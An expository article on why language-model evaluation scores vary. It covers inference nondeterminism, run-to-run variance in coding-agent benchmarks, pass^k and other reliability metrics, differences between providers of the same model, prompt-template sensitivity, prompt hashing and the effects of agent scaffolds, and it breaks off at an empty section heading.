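Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

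*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, rejects a common explanation for why the order changes between two identical requests in ordinary language-model serving. According to that explanation, the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. The company ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

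They trace the variation to the other users of the server. To save time, a server processes several people's requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each row among several cores and combines their partial sums. In the example above, one core alone gets 1,230, but if a second core adds the two fours separately, the total is 1,240. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the evaluator can neither see nor control.

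The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change the output, because the most likely token is well ahead of the others. But when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City.

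The company's remedy is batch-invariant computation, which keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. It required new versions of the three operations that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. In attention, the model draws on earlier tokens. The server might normally split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when it has four cores to fill, and into a different number of pieces at another time. The new version fixes the piece size at 256 tokens, so there are always three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With all three operations replaced, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

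The deterministic software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20% of its performance. Thinking Machines had put little work into optimising the code, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on the slowdown than to a fixed value.

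Batch-invariant computation makes outputs repeatable only for one combination of hardware and software, and a different GPU or library version can still change the result. It also doesn't make a score more accurate. If two tokens are nearly tied, the deterministic server picks the same one every time, so the evaluator can no longer see from repeated runs how close they were. The method is most useful for tracing a failure or checking someone else's result, since another person can regenerate the exact output. To estimate the error in a score, evaluators still need trials whose outputs can vary.

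### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much these effects matter for coding agents. They used three open models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Mistral's much larger Devstral 2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, the model's recommended setting and 0, for a total of twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories. A trajectory is everything the agent wrote and read in one trial.

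Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Four of the twelve show the pattern:

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% to 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% to 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% to 32.4% |
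| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% to 21.4% |

More runs would have widened the ranges, so the standard deviation is more useful. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an unchanged agent would beat its previous score by 2 points or more about one time in six. A developer who ran an agent ten times and published the best run would report a score about 2.3 points above the agent's true mean, on average. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run per agent.

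Setting the temperature to 0 did not lower the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and for some pairs it exceeded 1.5 points at that setting. Bjarnason and colleagues remark that the variance sometimes rises, but a standard deviation from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter, so it is safer to conclude only that the variance did not fall. Setting the temperature to 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent by 11 points, while Devstral 2 scored about the same at both temperatures (63.5% and 63.8%). Choosing temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore weaken the agent being measured without making its scores more repeatable.

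These figures are for benchmark accuracy. For generalised accuracy, a score of 34% on 500 items has a standard error of 2.1 points. A run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points would account for about half of the corresponding variance.

### How small differences grow

Bjarnason and colleagues also identified the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th at temperature 1.0 and the 32nd at temperature 0. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delays the split, but at both temperatures it comes within roughly the first 1% of the trajectory.

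In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to change the Paginator class in Django, a Python web framework. Their reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run proposed to "search for" the class, and the other proposed to "check" the source code. The first run searched only one file, whose location it had assumed, then inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

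When a model answers a short question, two runs with different wording often reach the same answer. An agent turns its words into commands and reads each command's output before deciding what to do next. After a few steps, two runs are working from different information, and nothing in particular makes them converge. In an extreme case, *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, reports scores from 0 to 0.679 for the same agent on one task, though the software started from an identical state each time. Scores varied most on tasks that spanned several applications and least on simple tasks in one application.

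This makes it plausible that results on longer tasks vary more, but the evidence is mostly individual cases, and a benchmark's total score can hide the variation. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding scaffold, scored between 17.3% and 18.7% in six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems. But 32.7% of the problems were solved in at least one run, so the agent solved different problems each time, and the gains and losses happened to cancel. The published pass@1 and pass@2 imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs, while the observed value was 0.5, so another six runs would probably be more spread out.

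### Average success and succeeding every time

Two agents can have the same pass@1 of 70% but differ in consistency. One might always solve the same 70% of the tasks and always fail the rest, while the other has a 70% chance of solving each task. Given five attempts at each task, the first would succeed all five times on 70% of the tasks, and the second on only 17%. Princeton researchers note in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that a fixed set of failures allows targeted remedies, unlike failures that change from run to run.

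Evaluators can tell the two agents apart by reporting pass^k, the chance that all of k trials succeed, next to pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If an item has c successes in m trials, the estimates for that item are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The harness then averages over items. In Bjarnason and colleagues' runs, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. An agent with fixed successes would have scored 34.4% on all three. One with an equal chance on every task would have had a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The real agent is in between, with some tasks it nearly always solves, some it never solves, and many that depend on luck. Devstral 2 in nano-agent was steadier, at 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

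Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether newer models have become more consistent. They borrowed the idea from aviation and nuclear engineering, where a good average does not excuse erratic behaviour. Their measure of outcome consistency is

C_out = (1/N) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of successful trials on a task and the sum runs over all N tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, one that succeeds in four trials out of five contributes 0.36, and an even split contributes 0. Two further measures compare the agent's actions across trials. The distributional one asks whether the agent used each type of action equally often, and the sequential one counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into another. Resource consistency tracks the spread in cost, time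 and similar quantities.

Researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from the customer-service test τ-bench. (The other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks had errors.) Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents chose similar types of action in each trial but performed them in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, a combined measure that also covers how well agents cope with disturbances and judge their own chances of success.

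Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more. A weak model may also look consistent because it fails many tasks every time, which earns full marks on this measure. With only five trials, a task with a true success rate of 50% would contribute 0.2 on average instead of 0, which raises every model's score somewhat. Pass^k doesn't reward consistent failure and is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent.

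How much variation between runs matters depends on whether someone checks the work. A programmer can discard a coding assistant's bad suggestions, so high average success may be enough, but a customer-service agent that issues refunds by itself has to be right every time.

### The same model from different companies

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produced) and sell access to it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that 23 of the 29 providers on one comparison service offered DeepSeek's V3/R1 models in late 2025. They found that providers of the same model differed in context length, supported interfaces and error reporting, and they argue that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using. They did not compare accuracy.

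Providers can change a model's answers in several ways. Many quantise the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. They also supply the chat template, which formats each message and tool description before the model reads it and is applied in addition to the harness's own prompt template. Errors in the chat template particularly affect tool use, because the model has learned to call tools in one exact format. The developers of the serving software vLLM found this with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises using only copies of the model whose chat templates date from after certain corrections. Providers may also limit the length of the input or output.

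Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, measures the combined effect with its Endpoint Accuracy Index. It runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference, then gives each provider the same three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 questions from the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam, and 25 questions about long documents. The index is the average score as a percentage of the reference. In late 2026, *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 providers of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Ten scored between 97% and 104%. The other five scored 93%, 92%, 90%, 81% and 78%, and the two lowest were large companies, Together AI and Google. All 15 advertised nearly the same context length, so differences in context length cannot explain the spread.

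The August results suggest why providers of the same model can score differently. Some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling against 37% for the reference, which Artificial Analysis attributes to how they read and format the calls. Some also produced far less reasoning at the same requested level. The GLM-5.2 providers with the tightest output limits cut the model off before it had finished reasoning and got half the reference score or less on Humanity's Last Exam. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. Artificial Analysis chose its questions to expose such differences, so the gaps on a full benchmark may well be smaller.

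An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found an even wider spread. It averaged four runs of GPQA Diamond for each of 15 providers of GLM-4.6, then a new model. The best provider scored about 80% and the worst less than 40%, according to the news site The Decoder. Chance could hardly move a four-run average on the same questions by more than a few points. Much of the gap came from empty, truncated or refused responses, which Epoch AI counted as wrong. Providers handled the older Qwen3 noticeably better. Together AI was among the best providers in this comparison but among the worst for gpt-oss-120b, so a provider's good result with one model is weak evidence of how well it will serve another.

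Model developers have begun to run their own checks on providers. After users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI traced many of them to wrong sampling settings, and its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six tests for providers, including a long mathematics test meant to reveal damage from quantisation that short tests miss. The full check takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

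### Which settings an evaluator can pin

To pin a setting is to fix it exactly, so that a later run can use the same one. How much an evaluator can pin depends mainly on who runs the model:

| Setting | Model hosted by a provider | Open-weight model on the evaluator's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Often, through a dated name | Yes, through the revision of the weights |
| Temperature | Often, but not for many reasoning models | Yes |
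| Random seed | Only with some providers | Yes |
| Output length | Up to the provider's limit | Up to the limits of the model and hardware |
| Chat template and numerical precision | Rarely | Yes |
| Serving software and hardware | No | Yes |
| Batch size | No | Yes, or batch-invariant software makes it irrelevant |

*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), an experiment on how surrounding text affects models' decisions, gives dated names for commercial models, such as gpt-5.6-sol-20260709. For open models, it also gives the software versions, numerical precision and GPU types. The open models processed one prompt at a time, which removes the effect of batch size. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* also records the exact software container and launch settings for most of its reference models.

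A dated model name identifies the model, but the provider can still change the software around it, so Artificial Analysis dates every result. A seed makes the random draws repeatable but doesn't remove rounding differences. Providers also don't always apply the settings an evaluator sends. When Epoch AI requested three levels of reasoning effort for gpt-oss-120b from Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, an intermediary, the setting got lost on the way and all three levels scored the same. A simple way to catch this is to compare the number of output tokens with that of a trusted run, since Artificial Analysis found that its lowest-scoring providers produced only about half as many as the reference.

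### Choosing the number of trials

An evaluator who cannot remove the variation can average over it. The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and the standard deviation between runs, σ, which a few pilot runs can estimate roughly. For two agents on the same fixed tasks, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

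runs. With Bjarnason and colleagues' median σ of 1.5 points, that is 9 runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect 1 point. A 5-point difference needs only two. Their 60,000 trajectories consumed 25.6 billion tokens, or about 213 million per run of the benchmark, so settling a 1-point difference between two such agents would take some 15 billion tokens. Few academic groups can afford that, and it is often more sensible to report that the agents are too close to separate.

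For a claim about new tasks, the previous section's formula for K trials per item applies instead. Small benchmarks need more repetition just to give a steady score on their own items. Artificial Analysis runs its 500 tool-calling tasks three times, its 250 exam questions ten times and its 25 long-document questions 25 times. Epoch AI says evaluators usually run the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times.

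Showing that an agent succeeds at a task every time takes far more than five trials. If it passes five times out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 successes in a row. Five trials per task can be enough to show that an agent is unreliable across a benchmark, but not that it is reliable on any one task.

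## Experiments that change only the prompt

Rerunning an evaluation with the same configuration measures how much its scores vary by chance. To measure the effect of the prompt, researchers keep the model, the items and the sampling settings fixed and change only the text around each item.

A prompt template fixes the wording of the instructions and their position relative to the question. It also fixes any worked examples and their order. Researchers call these examples "shots", so a five-shot prompt contains five solved items. Smaller choices include separators such as colons and line breaks, the option labels, and the answer format. The evaluator may add a system message, and the chat template then wraps the whole prompt.

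Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, print the templates from their experiments. Two of them would turn the photosynthesis question into prompts like these:

```
Answer the following multiple-choice question.
Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. oxygen  B. nitrogen  C. carbon dioxide  D. argon
Answer with only the letter of the correct option. Answer:
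```

```
Choose the correct answer: A, B, C, D.
Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. oxygen  B. nitrogen  C. carbon dioxide  D. argon
Correct answer letter:
```

A person would give the same answer to both prompts, but a model may not, because the prompts are different sequences of tokens and the probability of each answer depends on the whole sequence.

### Formatting and paraphrase in older models

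Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the formatting of prompts and kept the instructions and worked examples the same. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the spread, the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median spread across several Llama 2 and Falcon models was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Larger models, instruction-tuned models and prompts with more worked examples still showed large spreads.

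The spread grows with the number of formats tested. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would increase it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

A prompt format that suited one model often didn't suit another. With the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, when one model led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a second format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so testing more items would not have settled which model was better.

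Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of the instructions. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write paraphrases for 25 tasks and removed the faulty ones by hand, which left about 200 per task. They also used human-written paraphrases for 14 other tasks. They compared the resulting rankings of up to 16 open models using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every wording and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. T0pp came first of 11 models with one wording and ninth with another.

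Changing a single word could greatly affect accuracy. In tasks that asked for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-Large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Mizrahi and colleagues tested each template on only 100 items, where a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. Chance therefore explains some of the changes in model rankings between templates, but not effects as large as these.

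### HELM with five kinds of prompt

The Stanford researchers Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested newer models. They connected HELM to DSPy, a framework in which software can search for good instructions and worked examples. They ran six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods:

- HELM's standard prompt, with no worked examples and no request for reasoning;
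- the same instruction in DSPy's more structured layout;
- that layout with a request to reason step by step, known as chain of thought;
- BFRS, which collects examples that the model has solved correctly, tries random sets of up to three, and keeps the set that does best on validation items;
- MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and examples together and uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next.

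The average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the new layout and 66.2% with chain of thought. The two optimisers, which also used chain of thought, averaged 66.3%. Nearly all the gain came from asking for reasoning, which is more than a change of wording. The new layout made little difference on average but changed some individual scores substantially. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 40.4% to 55.8% on GPQA, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 84.0% to 77.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

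Aali and colleagues then compared the ranking under HELM's prompt with the ranking by each model's best score. The order changed on five of the seven benchmarks. They single out these pairs:

| Benchmark | Models | With HELM's prompt | With each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1%, 76.3% | 78.4%, 80.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 84.0%, 81.1% | 84.2%, 90.7% |
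| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0%, 21.0% | 34.7%, 35.3% |

The 95% intervals on these scores extend 2 or 3 points either way. GPT-4o's new lead on GSM8K is clear. On MedCalc-Bench a 13-point lead turned into a tie, and on MMLU-Pro neither lead is clearly larger than chance could produce. Picking the highest of five scores on the test items themselves also slightly inflates the results for the best prompts.

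o3 Mini, the only reasoning model in the study, gained the least from its best prompting method, an average of 2.3 points, compared with 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't tell them to, so an instruction to do so helps them less. But o3 Mini's score on GPQA still rose from 57.6% to 66.6% when only the prompt's layout changed.

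### Are reasoning models less sensitive?

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another gave the model the role of an expert instructor and a method to follow, and a third demanded only the letter. With these prompts, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Because a test with low power can miss a real difference, Ku also used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is reliably smaller than a chosen margin. Both models passed every test with a margin of 2 points.

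However, models that get 98% of the questions right have almost no room to improve. Two small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model are more informative. They scored about 57% and 63%, and neither score changed by more than 1.5 points between prompts, though the data were too noisy to establish that the prompts were equivalent. On a separate 77-question test, one of these models had ranged from 53% to 70% depending on the prompt, but this apparently significant effect disappeared on the larger set.

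Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2026) found larger drops in score in *Brittlebench*. They altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers, and recorded the largest drop from each type of change. Rewording the questions lowered scores by at most 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.2 for six open models and 5.7 for GPT-5. Typos and other damage to words lowered scores by up to 6.5 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, but that measures tolerance of careless input more than the effect of choosing a template. Adding stray characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt lowered scores by less than 2 points for the two commercial models and by up to 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

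A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, including swaps between models with nearly equal scores. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so all these results include some variation between runs. They also set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, so its losses are weak evidence about reasoning models. When Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three kinds of damage to words fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

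These results suggest that rewording a sound template usually moves a strong model's average by a point or less, with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning as the main exception. It is unclear whether this stability comes from reasoning or from better models, because Opus 4.5 and the open models were also steady under paraphrase when they answered directly. The newest models in either study date from 2025.

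### Does the sensitivity come from the scorer?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. If one template leads a model to write "C" and another "carbon dioxide", a scorer that accepts only the letter records a change in accuracy even though the answer is the same. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared conventional scoring with an LLM judge.

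On ARC-Challenge, the harder ARC questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. A range of 1.7 would fit.) For the same four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 under conventional scoring to 0.92 under the judge, where 1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order.

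This comparison changed the task as well as the scorer, because on multiple-choice questions the conventional method compared the probabilities of the options, whereas the judge read a written answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran a cleaner test by scoring the same outputs twice. When they asked five small models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions, the average score fell from 80% to 14%, well below chance. Their scorer looked for the answer letter only at the start of the output or of its last line. A more flexible search of the same outputs gave 76%.

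The older studies also give the argument some support. Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of single formatting edits moved accuracy by at least 5 points when they scored by matching the start of the output, compared with 11% when they scored by comparing the probabilities of the valid answers. In one task, Mizrahi and colleagues had models say which of two words rhymes with a third. Changing a comma to a colon raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 8% to 85%. Guessing would give 50%, so with the comma the model was probably answering in a form the scorer rejected, or answering a different question.

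Other results are harder to attribute to scoring. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that separating the instruction from a short text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points for all five models, both in sorting news by topic and in judging the sentiment of film reviews. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved scores by at most about 6 points in either direction. They suggest that a lone sentence may leave it unclear whether the model should classify the sentence or continue it, but they did not test this. The scorer may still have contributed, since Mistral 7B fell to 43% on the two-way sentiment task, which is worse than guessing.

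Hua and colleagues' own check with human markers also shows an effect that rigid scoring can't explain. People marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates, and the mark was the same under every template for only 52% of the questions. The average hardly changed because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual items came from the interaction between template and item, and a single template was rarely the best or worst for every item.

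With the judge, the rank correlation on GPQA Diamond was still only 0.50 for the four open models. A judge also has its own prompt. *AgentJudgeBench*, a 2026 test of judges for tool-using agents, reports that replacing one judge's detailed rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered its agreement with the reference marks by 4.8 to 6.5 points.

Hua and colleagues are probably right that scoring inflated many of the most dramatic early results. Their conclusion holds best for average scores of capable models on questions they mostly get right, and is much weaker for small models and individual hard items. Strict scoring rules also don't always distort results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their rule-based scorer, which recognises equivalent expressions, produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

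### One prompt, many prompts or the best prompt

If everyone uses the same public prompt, differences in wording can't explain differences between scores. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) sets out Ai2's standard for ten multiple-choice benchmarks and specifies the prompt text down to single spaces. Most prompts start with "Question:" and end with "Answer:", and each option letter has a space before it. Most models tokenize a letter differently at the start of a line than after a space, so the added space makes the label match the token the model has to produce. For each benchmark, the researchers hand-picked five worked examples so that the correct letters were balanced.

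OLMES is a 2024 standard that covers only multiple-choice questions and is meant for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The evaluator runs each model once with lettered options and once by comparing the probabilities of the full answers, and reports the higher score. This takes little compute, and anyone can compare the result with earlier OLMES scores without rerunning the older models. Because the effect of a format differs between models, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends testing how much results depend on using a fixed format.

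Averaging over many prompts makes the result less dependent on one choice of words. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to model developers, whose users will phrase requests in many ways. Running every item with 20 templates takes 20 times as many model calls as using one, but the evaluator can instead draw a template at random for each item. This gives the same expected score with only as many calls as a single run, though the standard error is larger. Mizrahi and colleagues used this method for OpenAI's models and repeated it 20 times. The average still depends on which templates are in the pool, and wordings that nobody would use can lower it.

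Sclar and colleagues prefer to report the range of scores across prompt formats. Their search algorithm, FormatSpread, runs most of its evaluations on the formats that look best or worst so far. With 320 formats and 2,500 items, there are 800,000 combinations, and the algorithm can estimate the range to within 2 points from 40,000 of them.

Someone building a product can choose its prompt, so they will care most about each model's best result, which can be very different from its average. On one rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B tied for first place at 74% with their best templates, but averaged 17% and 15% across all templates.

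Aali and colleagues spent less than $10 on their most expensive prompt optimiser run, but the longer prompts make every query cost more. BFRS and MIPROv2 added about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per query, compared with 164 for chain of thought. Tuning also requires items outside the test set. For MMLU-Pro, Aali and colleagues had only 35 validation items, on which a score of 65% has a standard error of 8 points. The prompt that MIPROv2 chose for Llama 3.3 scored 56.5% on the test, compared with 64.7% for HELM's untuned prompt.

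For a public comparison of models, a fixed prompt plus a few variants seems to give the most information for the compute used. If the models rank in the same order under every variant, there is little reason to run more.

### Prompt versions and hashes

Two evaluations can share a benchmark name and a number of worked examples but still use different prompts. Gu and colleagues give the example of "25-shot ARC-Challenge". Hugging Face's public leaderboard compared the probabilities of full answers and gave Llama 2 13B 59.4% and Llama 3 8B 60.2%. Meta used lettered options and reported 67.6% and 78.6%. The improvement was about 1 point in the leaderboard's format and 11 points in Meta's, but a reader who took the Llama 2 score from the leaderboard and the Llama 3 score from Meta would see an improvement of 19 points.

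Evaluators can avoid this by storing the template in a file with the harness code. A version-control system such as Git then keeps every past wording, and the log can record which revision the run used. Karmakar and Chatterjee publish their templates this way. The task should also have its own version number, shown next to the score and increased whenever the text changes, even by a comma. Readers can then see that results for versions 2 and 3 may not be comparable.

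People forget to update version numbers, so the harness should also record a hash, a short code computed from the prompt's text. The same text always gives the same hash, and any edit almost certainly gives a different one. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello world" starts with b94d27b9 and that of "Hello World" starts with a591a6d4.

The harness should hash the final text, after it has inserted the item, the worked examples and the system message. A hash of the template file would stay the same if the examples were reordered or a question was corrected. The harness can also apply the chat template before hashing if the model is open-weight, but for a hosted model it can hash only the request it sends, because the provider applies the template afterwards. Text that updates automatically, such as today's date in a system message, will change the hash every day unless the evaluator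 fixes it. The log also needs to include the full text, because a hash can't be used to work out what changed.

Suppose a team tests model A in January and gets 70%. In March a colleague adds "Think step by step" to the template without changing the version number. In April model B scores 75%, and the team's chart shows a 5-point improvement. But A would have scored 76% with the new template, so B may be no better. If the team had logged prompt hashes, it would have noticed that the January and April prompts differ, and could have run A again with the new template. If the provider had withdrawn A by then, the team could still have recovered the January template and run B with it.

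## Experiments that change the agent scaffold

In an agent evaluation, the prompt template supplies only a small part of what the model reads. The scaffold adds tool descriptions, command outputs and reminders as the model works. Researchers measure the scaffold's effect by running the same model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. Some of the papers below call the scaffold a "harness".

### What a scaffold decides

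More tools let an agent attempt more, but each one adds a description to the context and gives the agent another chance to pick the wrong tool. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites the software company Vercel, whose agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after its tools were cut from 15 to two. But adding a search assistant called WarpGrep raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer programming tasks, by about 2 points and reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

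A model retains nothing between steps, so the scaffold resends the history at each step. On a long task the history outgrows the context window, the most text the model can read at once, and the scaffold has to drop or condense old messages. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves the context that matters for the task. The programming interface can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax reported a gap of 23 points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

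Scaffolds also handle errors, sometimes so thoroughly that the model has little left to do. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, 2026) studied a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records from a deliberately unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the result. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed the duplicates and submitted the file by itself. On one task, seven models submitted identical, correct files. When Zhang and colleagues left these decisions to the models, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the other two scored 0.

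GPT-4o failed because it asked for page 0, although the pages start at 1, and the service rejected the request with a misleading signal to try again. In a longer test of 30 trials, it succeeded in the 14 where it eventually tried a different page and failed in the 16 where it kept repeating the same request. The scores of zero are harder to interpret, because some weak models fetched the records but couldn't write them all out in the required form.

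Limits on steps, tokens and time stop some agents that would have succeeded. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

An agent can also stop too early or accept a wrong answer. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds and sorted the failures. They classified 14 of OpenHands-SDK's 100 trials as plausible but wrong solutions, and none of Goose's or OpenCode's. Goose and OpenCode more often stopped without a solution, in 35 and 31 trials. By these counts, Goose and OpenCode failed in much the same way, although Vats and Golev describe a distinct pattern for each scaffold.

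Few experiments isolate one of these decisions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes a test of three increasingly complex scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The minimal scaffold had no retries or context condensation. The second added both and shortened the tool descriptions. The full version also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The average score of three models rose from 53% to 58% and then 63%. Each upgrade changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

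### The comparisons side by side

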